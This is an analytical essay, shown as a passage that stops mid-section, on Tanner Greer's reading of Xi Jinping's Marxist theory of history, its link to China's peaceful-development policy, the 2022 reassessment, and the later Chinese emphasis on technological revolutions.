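# Tanner Greer on Xi Jinping's theory of history and the place of technology in it

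## The Marxist theory of history and Greer's 2020 essay

Tanner Greer is an essayist who writes about China, strategy and military history on his website, The Scholar's Stage. He also directs the Center for Strategic Translation, which the American Governance Foundation launched in 2022 to help American decision makers understand China, according to an article he wrote that November in the magazine Palladium. In his essay *The Theory of History That Guides Xi Jinping*, published in Palladium on 8 July 2020, Greer argues that Xi, who has led the Communist Party of China since 2012, believes that history obeys laws, and that Chinese foreign policy follows from what Xi takes those laws to be. From 2024 on, Greer turned to a related claim, absent from the 2020 essay, that technological revolutions decide which nations lead the world.

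The laws come from Karl Marx. His theory, historical materialism, holds that changes in how societies produce things drive changes in their politics, law and ideas. Marx sketched it in about a page in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. Every society has certain productive forces, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) defines as land, technology and other means of production, together with workers' strength and knowledge. These forces suit certain relations of production, meaning who owns the land and tools and who works for whom. Law and government rest on those relations, and people's beliefs follow from them. But the forces tend to grow, and the relations that once helped production eventually become "fetters" on it. An era of revolution then begins.

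Marx summed up his theory by saying that the handmill gives you the feudal lord and the steam mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Shaw took the first half of that line as the title of *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*. Peasants can grind their own grain by hand, and a lord can live off a share of what they grow as long as the law ties them to his land. A steam mill costs more than any household has, and its owner needs workers who are free to leave the land and take a wage. The old law prevents them from leaving, and in Marx's account it eventually changes to suit the new technology.

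A theory like this can also justify a government. If history has laws and only one party has the science to understand them, then anyone who opposes that party is wrong about where the world is going. The Party's constitution, which Greer quoted in the notes to an earlier translation, Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation*, credits Marxism-Leninism with revealing these laws. Xi has said that only the Party can understand them, because earlier political forces pursued their own special interests and Marxism freed the Party from that limitation. In *Reflections on "Persist in Historical Materialism"*, the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2020) adds that the Party needs a reason to intervene in history as well as knowledge of its course. It finds that reason in dialectical materialism, the doctrine that change comes out of conflicts ("contradictions") which an organized vanguard can manage.

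### From laws to trends

In November 2014 Xi called China's ambassadors, ministers and military leaders to Beijing for a conference on foreign affairs. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Central Conference on Work Relating to Foreign Affairs* (2014), he told them not to let intricate developments block their view, and to observe the world "through the prism of historical laws". Greer builds his essay on instructions like these. Xi says that history has laws, so the Party's job is to work out where those laws are now taking the world, a direction Xi calls the trend of the times, and to move with it.

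Greer looked for an explanation of how an official should do this and found little. At a second conference, in 2018, Xi named three things to keep in view, which CGTN's *China Diplomacy* reported as history, the overall situation and China's own role in it. Yang Jiechi, the Politburo member assigned to explain Xi's diplomatic thought, repeats the three headings and then goes straight to Xi's conclusions under each. Greer calls the explanation "vague and impractical", which seems fair, since it gives an official no way to check Xi's reading of history.

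The slogan "great changes unseen in a century" sums up the conclusions. Party commentators point out that power and economic leadership passed from Britain to the United States a hundred years ago, and infer that a shift of the same size must be under way now, from developed to developing countries and from West to East. In 2014 Xi said that, whatever happened in the short run, the world would keep becoming multipolar, with several centres of power instead of one; economic globalization would continue; and peace and development would remain the underlying trend. He acknowledged obstacles to each, and Greer notes that Xi treats obstacles in Maoist fashion, as contradictions that arise from the same productive forces as the trend and cannot overturn it.

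Xi's claim that this trend cannot end depends on his appeal to productive forces, which no government controls. A trend that rested on American policy or the mood of voters could end at the next election.

### The Davos speech

Xi described the cause most fully to an audience of capitalists, an irony that Greer enjoys. He was opening the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum at Davos on 17 January 2017, three days before Donald Trump took office. In *President Xi's speech to Davos in full*, Xi (2017) first defended globalization, blaming war for the refugees then reaching Europe, and greedy finance and failed regulation for the financial crisis. He then said that globalization results from growing social productivity and from progress in science and technology, and that no person or country created it.

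Xi argues that because no one created economic globalization, no one can reverse it. He compares the world economy to an ocean and says that channeling its waters back into "isolated lakes and creeks" is "simply not possible". By his account, China at first hesitated to join the World Trade Organization, then decided that integration was a historical trend, joined, and adapted after some early difficulties.

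The speech has the same order of causes as the 1859 preface. Productive forces grow, trade and production spread across borders as a result, and governments have to adapt. The speech leaves out class struggle and revolution, as one would expect at Davos. Its argument may be Marxist, or it may just be what people usually say there. Many Western politicians in the 1990s also called globalization unstoppable and gave technology as the reason, without getting the idea from Marx.

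The Chinese text of Xi's 2017 Davos speech makes Greer's reading more likely. In the bilingual version, *習近平2017達沃斯演講(中英全文)*, the phrase translated as "social productivity" is *shehui shengchanli*, the standard Marxist term for social productive forces. Xi calls globalization an "objective requirement" of their development, and where the English has a "natural outcome" of technical progress, the Chinese has an inevitable one. The translators removed the Marxist doctrine for foreign listeners. Xi had included it in a January 2016 speech to provincial and ministerial officials, published in English as *A Deeper Understanding of the New Development Concepts* (Xi, 2021). There he credits Marx and Engels with the theoretical foundation for understanding globalization and cites the *Communist Manifesto* on the world market.

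Xi made a still plainer statement, which Greer does not quote, in a December 2013 lecture to the Politburo on historical materialism. The Party journal Qiushi printed the lecture in January 2020, as Xinhua's *Xi's article on historical materialism, Marxism of modern China to be published* (2020) announced. In the Chinese text that Backer reproduces, Xi calls the productive forces the most active and most revolutionary factor in social progress. He also warns against treating them as a simple one-way cause, because politics and law also affect the economy. That leaves more room for human choice than Greer's essay does when it describes the forces of history as "independent of human will". Even at Davos, Xi wanted governments to "adapt to and guide" globalization, which suggests he thought they had some influence over it.

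Xi's own account of history raises a larger difficulty. His 2016 speech divides globalization into three stages: a world market that colonial powers built before the First World War, two parallel markets during the Cold War, and a single market again after 1991. In the second stage, politics kept the world market divided for some forty years even as technology advanced. A defender could answer that the division was temporary and that the productive forces prevailed in the end. That may be right, but a law that allows forty-year interruptions is little help to a diplomat planning for the next ten years.

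Philosophers have found the same weakness in Marx. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats G. A. Cohen's reconstruction of Marx's theory as the most rigorous available. Cohen held that economic systems last while they develop the productive forces and fall when they stop. Jon Elster asked what makes this happen, since nobody is steering history toward that result. One possible answer, borrowed from Darwin, is that people try various arrangements and the productive ones spread. This mechanism is plausible, but evolution by chance variation doesn't justify long-range forecasts, which were the point of Marx's theory. The historical record also supports the theory only in part, since some economies stagnated for long periods without a revolution. These objections don't show that Xi is wrong about globalization, but they do mean the theory can't justify the certainty of "will not change."

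### Why peaceful development

Greer argues that if Xi is right about the trend, China should be peaceful because the trend determines which tools of power are effective. The Party's goal is national rejuvenation, the return of China to its former eminence, and by Greer's account its leaders hold that an international order built on liberal ideas can never be safe for a Leninist state. So China has to grow stronger and change that order as it grows. When economies are integrating and poorer countries are rising, a state gains most by becoming a partner that others cannot do without, and armies are a poor means to that end. In his companion post on The Scholar's Stage, *Xi Jinping and the Laws of History*, Greer offers the Iraq War as the example of what armed intervention achieves.

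The Party calls this policy peaceful development. Xi gave a historical argument for it in January 2013, soon after taking over. In China Daily's *Strengthen the Foundation for Pursuing Peaceful Development* (2021), he says that those who sought expansion by force all failed, and that this is "a law of history". Elsewhere he calls peaceful development the Party's "strategic choice", a phrase Greer emphasizes, since leaders choose a strategy for a purpose and under certain conditions. Greer argues that China's leaders chose the course most likely to make it great, given the world as they saw it, and rejects the idea that China is peaceful by nature or culture.

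The policy predates Xi. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *Thoughts from the Chairman* that the phrase had been a mainstay of Chinese diplomacy for more than a decade and had served as a "conceptual brake" on military spending, with the Soviet Union's arms race as the example to avoid. Swaine, in *Xi Jinping's Address to the Central Conference*, likewise found that Xi adopted long-standing Chinese assessments of the world and, based on them, gave diplomacy a larger and more active role.

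Greer reads peaceful development as including coercion, since Beijing can threaten to cut off countries that depend on the Chinese market. This goes further than the essay's sources. Greer cites a line from the 2014 conference, that the world's dependence on China has deepened along with China's dependence on the world. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs account, Xi draws a mild lesson from this, that planners should make coordinated use of markets, resources and rules at home and abroad. He does not tell anyone to use this dependence to coerce other countries. Greer reasonably infers that from Beijing's conduct, including boycotts and closing its market to people who offend it, though most of the essay relies on texts.

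The texts set a limit on peace. At the January 2013 session, Xi said that China would "never give up" its legitimate rights and that no country should expect it to trade away its core interests (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2013, *Xi vows no surrender on 'legitimate rights, core interests'*).

Greer traces many policies to this theory. The largest is the Belt and Road Initiative, an infrastructure programme that ties developing countries to the Chinese economy. Greer says Beijing has spent trillions on it. Beijing also founds new international institutions, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and presses for changes in existing ones. It prefers economic and technological partnerships to military alliances. It wants to build the world's next digital networks and influence their technical standards. Party agents cultivate foreign politicians and civic groups, often with bribes, as part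 of United Front work. At home, under Xi's "holistic" idea of national security, threats to ideology, culture and the economy rank alongside military ones. Greer also includes Beijing's use of trade to punish foreigners.

The link between theory and policy is looser here than in the rest of the essay. Yang Jiechi moves from the trend of the times to phrases such as "community of shared destiny for humankind", and Greer then lists the policies he thinks these phrases cover. Some of these policies would make sense for any rising trading power, regardless of its leader's views on Marx. Greer concedes in the companion post that he gave the list little depth because he was more interested in explaining the reasons for Chinese strategy than in describing its content.

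### How Greer read the sources

After Greer's 2019 translation of a Xi speech did well, Palladium's editors asked him for another. By his account in the Scholar's Stage post, he could find no untranslated speech of similar importance. Most of what Xi says is eventually translated into English, but readers lack the context to understand the slogans. Greer therefore offered to follow one theme through many documents instead.

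Greer came to the theme by trying to explain why Chinese leaders talk constantly of peaceful development while the defence budget rises sharply. He was uncomfortable dismissing the talk as propaganda because he had relied on some of the same speeches to argue that Beijing sees itself in an ideological contest with the United States. In his view, the speeches work more like "instruction manuals" for officials than like campaign speeches.

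Greer searched two English volumes of Xi's collected speeches, *The Governance of China*, for the phrase and related ideas, and checked the Chinese edition where the wording mattered. The Party had not published Xi's speech at the 2018 conference, so he used reports from the state news agency Xinhua and two long summaries by Yang, whom he ranks as arguably the second most authoritative voice on Chinese diplomacy. To interpret obscure slogans, he looked for commentaries in the People's Daily and from the Party School. He tried not to assume that the Party uses words such as "democracy" the way others do. Because Xi rarely defines his terms, Greer inferred the meaning of each from the ideas that repeatedly appear next to it.

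Greer arrived at his thesis by noticing that talk of peaceful development kept appearing beside talk of the trend of history. This method is good at showing which ideas the Party puts together, but weaker at showing which idea came first. If the leadership had settled on trade and patience for ordinary reasons and looked for a Marxist justification afterwards, the speeches would have much the same pattern.

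Greer names several people who had already written or spoken about Xi's determinism, among them the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd. In a June 2018 speech, *Kevin Rudd on Xi Jinping, China and the Global Order*, Rudd described Chinese planners studying "underlying historical trends" before they set a new direction. Greer thought others had neglected the connection between this determinism and peaceful development, although the Jamestown Foundation's *China Overhauls Diplomacy to Consolidate Regional Leadership, Outline Strategy for Superpower Ascent* had already tied the trends Xi named in 2014 to the orders he gave at the same conference.

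Technology has a modest place in Greer's essay. The essay draws on the Davos speech to present technology as a cause of globalization, and it includes digital networks and technical standards as one field of policy. Greer does not mention artificial intelligence. Xi mentioned it once at Davos, listing it with 3-D printing among new technologies that had yet to produce new growth. In the 2016 speech, Xi also told officials that industrial revolutions had made first Britain and then the United States the leading power, but Greer did not use that passage in 2020.

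Greer also left out the armed forces, and said so. His short answer to why a country committed to peaceful development builds up its military was Taiwan. The buildup can fit with that commitment because Beijing counts Taiwan as its own territory, and Xi's law of history condemns only aggression and expansion.

### If the trend changes

Greer published the essay in the first summer of the pandemic, when borders were closed and trade was collapsing. He worried at the end that if China keeps the peace because Xi believes globalization is irreversible, a reversal could endanger that peace. He does not predict how China would respond. He thinks the Party has no doctrine ready for a world in which Xi has misread the trend, and that nobody can know beforehand which tools it would use once trade and economic pressure stopped working.

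Xi might take a long time to notice if his theory were wrong, because it lets him explain every setback as a "contradiction." He used Marx's preface this way in the 2013 lecture. Marx wrote that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, so Xi argued that the survival of capitalism and the fall of the Soviet Union are no evidence against the final victory of socialism. He could explain tariffs and broken supply chains the same way. China Daily (2025) was still reprinting the Davos passage on globalization in May 2025, eight years after the speech and despite the trade war in between.

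If he did notice, much would depend on whether he thinks his law about force always holds or holds only under certain conditions. Taken literally, his January 2013 statement that aggressors have always failed has no conditions. A leader who believed that would have no more reason to start a war in a world of closed markets than in an open one. Greer reads the law as true of an age of integration and perhaps of no other, and Xi's own account of history supports that reading. In the 2016 speech, plunder and "occupation by force" built the first world market, and the countries that did the plundering became rich and dominant. If Xi thinks force stopped benefiting aggressors because the productive forces changed, he has no reason in principle to rule out that it could benefit them again.

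## Whether Xi believes in laws of history, and whether they guide policy

Xi's theory affects Chinese policy only if he believes it or his officials act on it. He could believe in laws of history and still make each decision for other reasons, and his officials could follow the doctrine even if he adopted it for convenience.

### Speeches as instructions

Greer takes the theory seriously largely because of who attended the conferences in 2014 and 2018. In the Palladium essay he points out that the audience included the full Politburo, the leaders of the United Front, the generals and every serving ambassador. He concedes that talk of inevitability might also impress foreigners whom Beijing cannot charm, or restore the flagging faith of Party members, but he doubts that anyone would call every ambassador home just to hear propaganda. Xi has given more speeches on foreign affairs than any previous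 general secretary, and he put himself at the head of new coordinating bodies because the existing apparatus tended to act independently. A leader with that problem needs texts his subordinates can work from, which is why Greer compares them to "instruction manuals".

Such conferences are also rare. The one Xi held in December 2023 was his third and only the fifth since Mao's death, according to Thomas (2024), in *Xi Signals Firm Strategy but Flexible Tactics at China's Central Foreign Affairs*. Thomas, too, treats them as the occasions when the leadership gives Party members its authoritative assessment of the world.

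The history of one such assessment is better evidence than the guest list. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Peace and Development are the Theme of the Times* traces it back to Mao. Mao judged that war and revolution defined the age and told the Party to plan for an attack, so China built heavy industry deep in the mountains and aided revolutionaries abroad. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping declared that peace and development were the great issues of the day, and two months later he cut the army to free resources for growth. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Party let academics and theorists debate all summer whether Deng's judgment still held. The supporters of globalization won, and Jiang Zemin then called the first two decades of the new century a "period of strategic opportunity", meaning that China could concentrate on getting richer.

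The summer-long argument over the phrase suggests that it affected decisions. But the 1985 episode also supports a sceptical reading. By the Center's own account, Deng had to revise Mao's judgment to turn the Party toward economic development, which suggests that he knew what he wanted before he announced where history was going.

Rudd makes a broader claim than Greer. In *The World According to Xi Jinping*, published in Foreign Affairs shortly before the Party Congress of October 2022, he writes that under Xi ideology drives policy more often than the reverse. He calls Xi's outlook Marxist nationalism. It combines Leninist control of politics, Marxist intervention in the economy and a nationalist foreign policy with a belief that history is irreversibly on China's side. Part of his evidence is a speech that Xi gave to a closed meeting of Party leaders in 2013 and that leaked three months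 later. Xi warned them that a regime's collapse often begins with its ideas, and a long purge of the Party followed. The leak shows that Xi talks about ideology in private as well as in public, but the speech was more about loyalty and subversion, which any autocrat worries about, than about productive forces.

Rudd's argument from the economy is stronger. He expects Xi's preference for state firms and Party control to slow growth, and he expects Xi to adjust it as little as he can. If so, Xi is accepting slower growth because of his beliefs, which a purely cynical leader would not do.

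### What kind of Marxist

Tsang and Cheung (2024) reach a different view in *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* by comparing Xi's words with the policy plans made during his years in power, and then with what officials carried out. They find little commitment to socialist ideals and much concern for the safety of the regime and its leader. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Steve Tsang* (2024), Tsang calls Xi "at best a poor Marxist" because Xi accepts neither the eventual withering away of the state nor distribution according to need. Tsang says that by Marxism Xi means Leninism, with the Party permanently in charge of everything. Xi's aim, in Tsang's account, is to use Leninism to restore the greatness he sees in China's past.

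In *Is Xi Jinping a Marxist?* (2024), Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at the RAND Corporation, reviews this book together with Rudd's *On Xi Jinping*. He admires Rudd's research but thinks the label "Marxist" needs heavy qualification. Xi's government jails labour activists and student Marxists. When his "common prosperity" campaign against inequality raised hopes of a European-style welfare state, Xi warned in the Party's main journal against "welfareism" that supports lazy people. Blanchette thinks this sounds more like Milton Friedman than Marx. By 2024 the campaign had faded, while national security, which Xi plainly cares about, had changed drastically.

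These are good arguments against calling Xi a socialist, but they are much weaker against Greer's thesis. It requires Xi to accept Marx's view of how history moves, which he can do without sharing Marx's hopes for the working class. Blanchette accepts most of what the thesis requires. He writes that Xi regards national rejuvenation as inevitable, and he expects future historians to discover how far ideology drove Xi's decisions, just as the archives showed that Soviet and Chinese leaders acted on ideology during the Cold War. Tsang says that Xi normally approaches foreign policy ideologically and becomes a realist when he senses a threat to his own or the Party's hold on power. So Rudd's critics mostly agree with him that ideas matter to Xi, but disagree about which ideas do.

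The Asan Forum's *Xi Jinping as Historian* identifies Marxism as one of four strands in Xi's use of the past, alongside premodern Chinese, nationalist and global ones. The strands don't fit together well. Marx thought the past was worse than the communist future, while in Xi's story China starts out great, falls into a century of humiliation and climbs back. The strands also give Xi more than one explanation for why China seeks peace. At a celebration of Confucius's birthday in 2014, he said that China's love of peace has deep roots in Confucianism and is still China's basic concept for dealing with other countries. If Xi meant this, Greer's reading of peaceful development as a strategy is incomplete. But he may have been only suiting the explanation to the occasion, in which case he may do the same when he talks about productive forces.

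### Reasons found afterwards

A thorough sceptic would say that the theory only justifies what China's leaders have already decided. The Australian Department of Defence's *The Looking Glass* (2022) similarly argues that politicians such as Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state, exaggerate the role of ideology when they trace Chinese policy to communist doctrine.

The most careful evidence for this view comes from *Policy Continuity with Rhetorical Escalation* (Pei 2022), which compares the reports that China's leaders gave to the Party Congresses of 2012, 2017 and 2022. Pei found that most of the substance of the 2022 report was old, although Xi used the word "security" 91 times, up from 55 in 2017. Xi had put forward his "holistic" idea of national security in 2014, and the military programme of 2022 described what China was already doing. Xi had reportedly told the drafters to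 bring out the "fighting spirit". The darker tone was politically useful because foreign threats helped to justify a third term for Xi and could later excuse a weak economy.

The slogan "great changes unseen in a century" lends the sceptics more support. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *How to See and Recognize Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, Chinese academics began using the phrase after the 2008 financial crisis, Yang Jiechi made it a tenet of Xi's diplomatic thought in 2017, and Xi presented it to the assembled diplomats the next year. Slogans like this start out vague, and officials and scholars then compete to attach their own ideas and budgets to them. Commentators have counted populist parties, pandemics and breakthroughs in artificial intelligence among the great changes.

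In 2019 two Chinese state think tanks asked six scholars what the phrase meant. All six connected it with the collapse of the imperial order after the First World War, and most named Donald Trump's election and Brexit as signs that the West was now declining in turn. They disagreed about whether China should expect mainly opportunity, as Jin Canrong did, or mainly danger, as Zhu Feng did. An ambassador could not derive instructions from a phrase that allows both readings. But none of the six questioned that the world order was changing, so the slogan may have limited the debate without settling it.

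Rudd also suggests how a doctrine could have effects even if its author doesn't believe it. He argues that once a judgment about foreign threats becomes a formal conclusion and passes down through the bureaucracy, the system might begin to work as if war were inevitable. Officials under instructions to plan for war will do so whether or not the doctrine's author was sincere. So even if the sceptics are right about Xi's motives, they may be wrong about how much the theory matters.

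### How readers took the essay

The documented response to Greer's essay in 2020 was modest. Jordan Schneider interviewed him that August for the hundredth episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. The announcement, *Scholarstage on Xi, War in Taiwan, the CCP Toolkit* (Schneider, 2020), lists Xi's ideology as one of several topics. Greer's own organisation, the Center for Strategic Translation, cites the essay in a footnote for the idea that a statesman should ride the tides of history. Witnesses before Congress have also quoted Greer, but he says on The Scholar's Stage that they were quoting his earlier translation of a Xi speech.

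The most substantial reply came in October 2020 from Coby Goldberg, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security. In *Assessing the Impact of Dialectical Materialism on Xi Jinping's Strategic Thinking*, Goldberg (2020) quotes the "instruction manuals" passage and accepts its argument, but adds a point Greer had mostly left out, that in dialectical materialism conditions never stop changing, so the correct policy changes too. The Party set out to eradicate capitalists under Mao but later admitted them as members, and it treated the United States as an enemy in the 1950s and a partner in the 1970s. Xi has told Party members that "objective reality is not fixed". Goldberg concludes that if conditions came to favour fragmentation and conflict, China would behave very differently.

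An anonymous reader of Greer's companion post had made much the same point more bluntly in July, writing that if the Party decided history was heading toward militarism, it would drop peaceful development at once. Greer replied that this was "probably correct", though he wasn't sure how easily the Party's judgment would change. Another reader thought China was arming for more than Taiwan. Greer agreed, but said that Taiwan is the main contingency the Party builds its forces for, and that a war with the United States would be fought there. A third reader compared Xi's outlook to Western progressives' talk of being on the right side of history.

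### The 2022 reassessment

Greer had ended by asking what Beijing would do if the trend changed. In October 2022 Xi told the Party Congress that a backlash against globalization was rising, that the world had entered "a new period of turbulence and change", and that the Party should prepare for worst-case scenarios.

At the 2022 Party Congress, Xi also dropped two formulas that had guided policy for decades: Deng's judgment on peace and development, which implied that a major war was unlikely, and Jiang's "period of strategic opportunity". The Party had affirmed both in 2012, 2017 and 2020, according to *China's Party Congress Report Highlights New Challenges* (2022) from CNA, an American research organisation. Xi said instead that opportunities, risks and challenges existed side by side. He still called the historical trends of peace and development "unstoppable", but added that the deficit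 in peace and development was growing. Gitter and Erdahl, of the Center for Advanced China Research, considered the omission of the two formulas the most significant change in the Party's language on foreign affairs. Brookings' *Douzheng unraveling Xi Jinping's call for struggle* notes that the same Congress added the word "struggle" to the Party constitution.

If the formulas guide policy, policy should have changed after the formulas did. The Center for Strategic Translation thinks it did, and points to the defence budget, which grew by more than 7% in 2023 while forecasters expected the economy to grow by about 5%. This is weak evidence, because Greer was already puzzling over a soaring defence budget in July 2020, and Xi was still affirming peace and development that September. Other hard measures also came before the Congress. Rudd's article, published before it opened, describes missile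 drills that simulated a blockade of Taiwan, and a 2020 plan to make China more self-reliant while other economies came to depend on it more.

The next conference on foreign affairs, in December 2023, replaced the list of unchanging trends that Xi gave China's diplomats in 2014, which had included economic globalization. Xinhua's *Central conference on work relating to foreign affairs held in Beijing* (2023) lists three things that will not change: the direction of human progress, the forward movement of history "amid twists and turns", and the trend toward a shared future for the international community. A trade war could have disproved the earlier claim about globalization, but it is hard to think of an event that would disprove any of the new claims.

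Yet the gloomier assessment of 2022 had led, if anything, to more conciliatory diplomacy. The conference still told officials to "resolutely oppose" attempts to roll back globalization and to work for a version of it that benefits everyone. Thomas saw a turn away from abrasive "wolf warrior" diplomacy and an effort to win over developing countries while dividing the West. Beijing had put new money into the Belt and Road two months earlier, and in March 2024 Xi told American executives that the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate.

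Xi was still defending open trade in November 2026, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, called protectionism "rampant" but noted that world trade was still growing. He described whether to "open doors or close doors" as one of the hard questions of the times. At Davos he had said that closing them was impossible. Speeches to business leaders aren't the place to look for doctrine, but both speeches had that kind of audience, and in the nine years between them Xi went from describing openness as a law to recommending it as a choice.

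### Whether anything could settle it

The timing favours the sceptics, because Xi revised his account of history only after the trade war had begun in 2018, the pandemic had followed and Beijing had adjusted its policy. Tsang and Cheung's view also fits, since a leader who puts the regime's security first would talk more about security as relations with Washington got worse. But their view would have fitted a much harsher turn equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for it. Greer's thesis survives in a weaker form. Xi qualified his judgment of the trend without reversing it, and Chinese policy likewise combined more preparation for conflict with a continued commitment to trade, though any large exporter with a hostile rival might have done the same.

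Goldberg's point about dialectics makes the problem worse. Under the theory, China should trade if integration continues, but a breakdown in integration could justify force. No Chinese policy could then show that Xi had stopped following the theory. The theory of history may be untestable in this form, but whether Xi acts on it is a question about one man and his government, and evidence can help answer it.

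One way to test whether the theory guides policy is to find a case where it and China's interests favored different policies. Rudd offers one from the 1950s, when Mao thought it dialectically inevitable that the United States would attack China. The attack never came, and Rudd suggests that relations might have thawed a decade sooner without this belief. Even this example is uncertain, because American and Chinese troops had just fought in Korea, which gave Mao reason to fear an attack regardless of Marxist theory. Records of leaders' private conversations would be better evidence, but those from Xi's years are closed.

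The order of events is easier to observe. The next Party Congress is due in 2027. If Xi announces there that the age of integration is over, and China then cuts its dependence on foreign markets and shifts money to the army faster than it already was, that would be good evidence for Greer and Rudd. If the spending changes before the announcement, the sceptics will again have the better explanation.

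## Technological revolutions as the turning points of history

In March 2024 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented the government's economic priorities for the year to the national legislature. Expanding domestic demand had come first in 2023, but Li now put two goals ahead of it. The first was to modernize industry by developing "new quality productive forces", Xi's phrase from 2023 for production based on advanced technology. The second was to strengthen the country through science and education. These priorities were an odd response to China's troubles, which the German Marshall Fund's *Xi Jinping and China's Techno-Industrial Drive* lists as weak consumer confidence, indebted local governments and a long slump in property. Many economists, some of them Chinese, wanted the government to get households spending.

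Greer and Nancy Yu, a research assistant at his Center for Strategic Translation, tried to explain the choice in "Xi Believes China Can Win a Scientific Revolution", which Foreign Policy published on 30 April 2024. In the companion post *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science*, Greer (2024) adds that China's leaders are not stupid, so if the economists are plainly right, somebody has to explain why the Politburo disagrees. He argues that its members hold a theory of history in which a few technological breakthroughs decide which countries lead the world.

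Greer breaks the theory into three premises. The first is that scientific and technological power matters more than anything else to a nation's strength and growth. The second is that it advances in sudden leaps, and whoever leaps first gains a disproportionate share of wealth and power. The third is that the next leap has already begun. The urgency of Chinese policy depends on all three. If technology advanced steadily, for example, China could fix its property market first and catch up later.

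### Steam, electricity and the Qing

The Party calls such a leap a "new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation". The Center for Strategic Translation's *New Round of Techno-Scientific Revolution and Industrial Transformation* dates the phrase's official debut to a 2013 Politburo study session on innovation, one of Xi's first. Historians often count three earlier rounds. The first brought steam power to Britain in the 18th century, the second brought steel, industrial chemicals and electricity to Europe and the United States from the mid-19th, and the third brought the transistor, the computer and the internet. Chinese leaders have noticed that Britain and the United States, the two dominant powers of the past three hundred years, were also the leading innovators. Chinese schoolchildren learn a short version of this lesson, that "the backward will be beaten".

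Xi made this argument at length on 30 May 2016 to about four thousand scientists, engineers and officials. The Chinese text, in China University of Geosciences (Wuhan)'s *科技三会学习资料选编* (2016), opens with a history running from the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries through steam and electrification to quantum theory and relativity, which Xi credits with leading to nuclear energy, spaceflight and computers. He says technological revolutions always change the pattern of world development. In his account, some countries seized the "rare opportunity" and quickly gained in wealth, science and military strength. China missed one revolution after another, "due to various domestic and foreign reasons" in Greer and Yu's translation, and sank from a world power to a half-colonized country that others bullied.

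Greer and Yu read this as a story about the Qing, the dynasty that ruled China until 1912. They say the Chinese see it as a symbol of any great power that refuses to see a technological revolution coming. Xi is vaguer about who was to blame. He also names no winners in this speech, though he had named Britain and the United States to provincial officials that January. For the American part of the story, Greer and Yu turn to Wang Huning, Xi's favourite intellectual on the Politburo Standing Committee. Wang had been shaken by the material wealth he saw in the United States, and he wrote in 1991 that the way to overtake the Americans was to surpass them in science and technology.

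Foreign readers get little of this history because the official English version, *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology* (Xi, 2021), omits it and starts with the importance of innovation. Xi still says that the countries that became world leaders through innovation all had cutting-edge technology in key fields, but without the discussion of the Qing, this sounds like ordinary advice about research.

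Xi's dating of the next revolution has stayed conveniently vague. In 2016 he described it as gathering strength. In a 2018 speech, *Strive to Become the World’s Primary Center for Science*, he placed China at a "historical crossroads" and said the revolution was already reshaping the world economy. Earlier revolutions took decades, so a slow start doesn't refute him, and he can go on saying for a long time that the revolution is in its opening stages.

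### How much of this comes from Marx

Greer and Yu trace the story to four sources: historical materialism, the New Culture movement of the early 20th century, the Party's triumphal accounts of China's modern rise, and Western scholarship on the rise and fall of great powers. The New Culture intellectuals wanted to know why China had fallen victim to imperialism. Greer adds Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, who popularized the idea of a "fourth industrial revolution".

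The Party probably got vocabulary from Schwab more than the idea itself, since he published in 2015 and 2016 and the Party had adopted its own phrase in 2013. Chinese reformers were already discussing a "new technological revolution" in the 1980s, when they read the American futurist Alvin Toffler. The Soviet Union also had a very similar slogan. In *Why Science Dominates China's Political Culture*, Yu traces the prominence of science in China back a century and a half, to well before the Chinese Communist Party was founded.

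The 2016 texts do contain real Marxism, however. Xi reminded his audience that Deng had declared science and technology to be a productive force in 1978. Greer and Yu translate one of Xi's phrases as "societal productivity", but the Chinese is the Marxist term "social productive forces", which he also used at Davos. The innovation strategy that the Party and government issued that month describes science and technology as a revolutionary force in the highest sense, which is how Engels described Marx's view of science. It also orders officials to adjust any "relations of production" that hold innovation back. This follows the argument of Marx's 1859 preface but omits revolution. The relations of production here are the management of research, the economy and government, and administrators are supposed to adapt them.

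Marx's epochs were modes of production, such as feudalism and capitalism, each with its own ruling class and class of workers. The steam mill mattered to him because it brought a new class to power. In Xi's story, technological revolutions change which nation comes out ahead, whereas Marx would have asked which class did. Steam, electricity and computers all arrived within industrial society, and in Britain and the United States capitalists were in charge before and after each of them.

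Xi's choice of quotation shows how much the two stories differ. He cites Marx's remark that gunpowder, the compass and printing signalled the coming of bourgeois society. Gunpowder blew up the knights, the compass opened the world market, and printing served Protestantism and the revival of science. Xi uses the remark to honour China's ancient inventions, but bourgeois society came to Europe even though China had all three first. At most, the quotation supports a law that a country may gain little from inventing something first.

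The new theory also gives human choice a larger role than the one Greer described in 2020. A technological revolution arrives whether or not anyone wants it, as globalization did in the Davos speech, but a government can recognize it or fail to. On this account, China lost more than a century because the Qing failed to. The new theory implies more rivalry between countries, too, because many can rise together through trade, but most will be disappointed if the first to leap ahead takes a disproportionate share of the gains.

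### The CICIR chapter

Greer and Yu took a fuller Chinese statement of the theory from a 2021 book about national security and the rise and fall of great powers. Its authors work at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Dylan Levi King, who translated one chapter, thinks a single analyst in CICIR's institute of world economics probably wrote that chapter, and that CICIR's readers are the leadership or its advisers.

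Greer summarizes the chapter as saying that great powers rise because they master new technologies. In the full text, in the Center for Strategic Translation's *General Laws of the Rise of Great Powers*, the analysts are more cautious. They call population, territory and natural resources the most fundamental factors, and hold that no country can become a great power without such advantages. Portugal and the Netherlands rose through commerce and sea power, then declined quickly because they were too small. At its peak, Britain had 2% of the world's people and more than 30% of its output, but its share of output fell when bigger countries industrialized.

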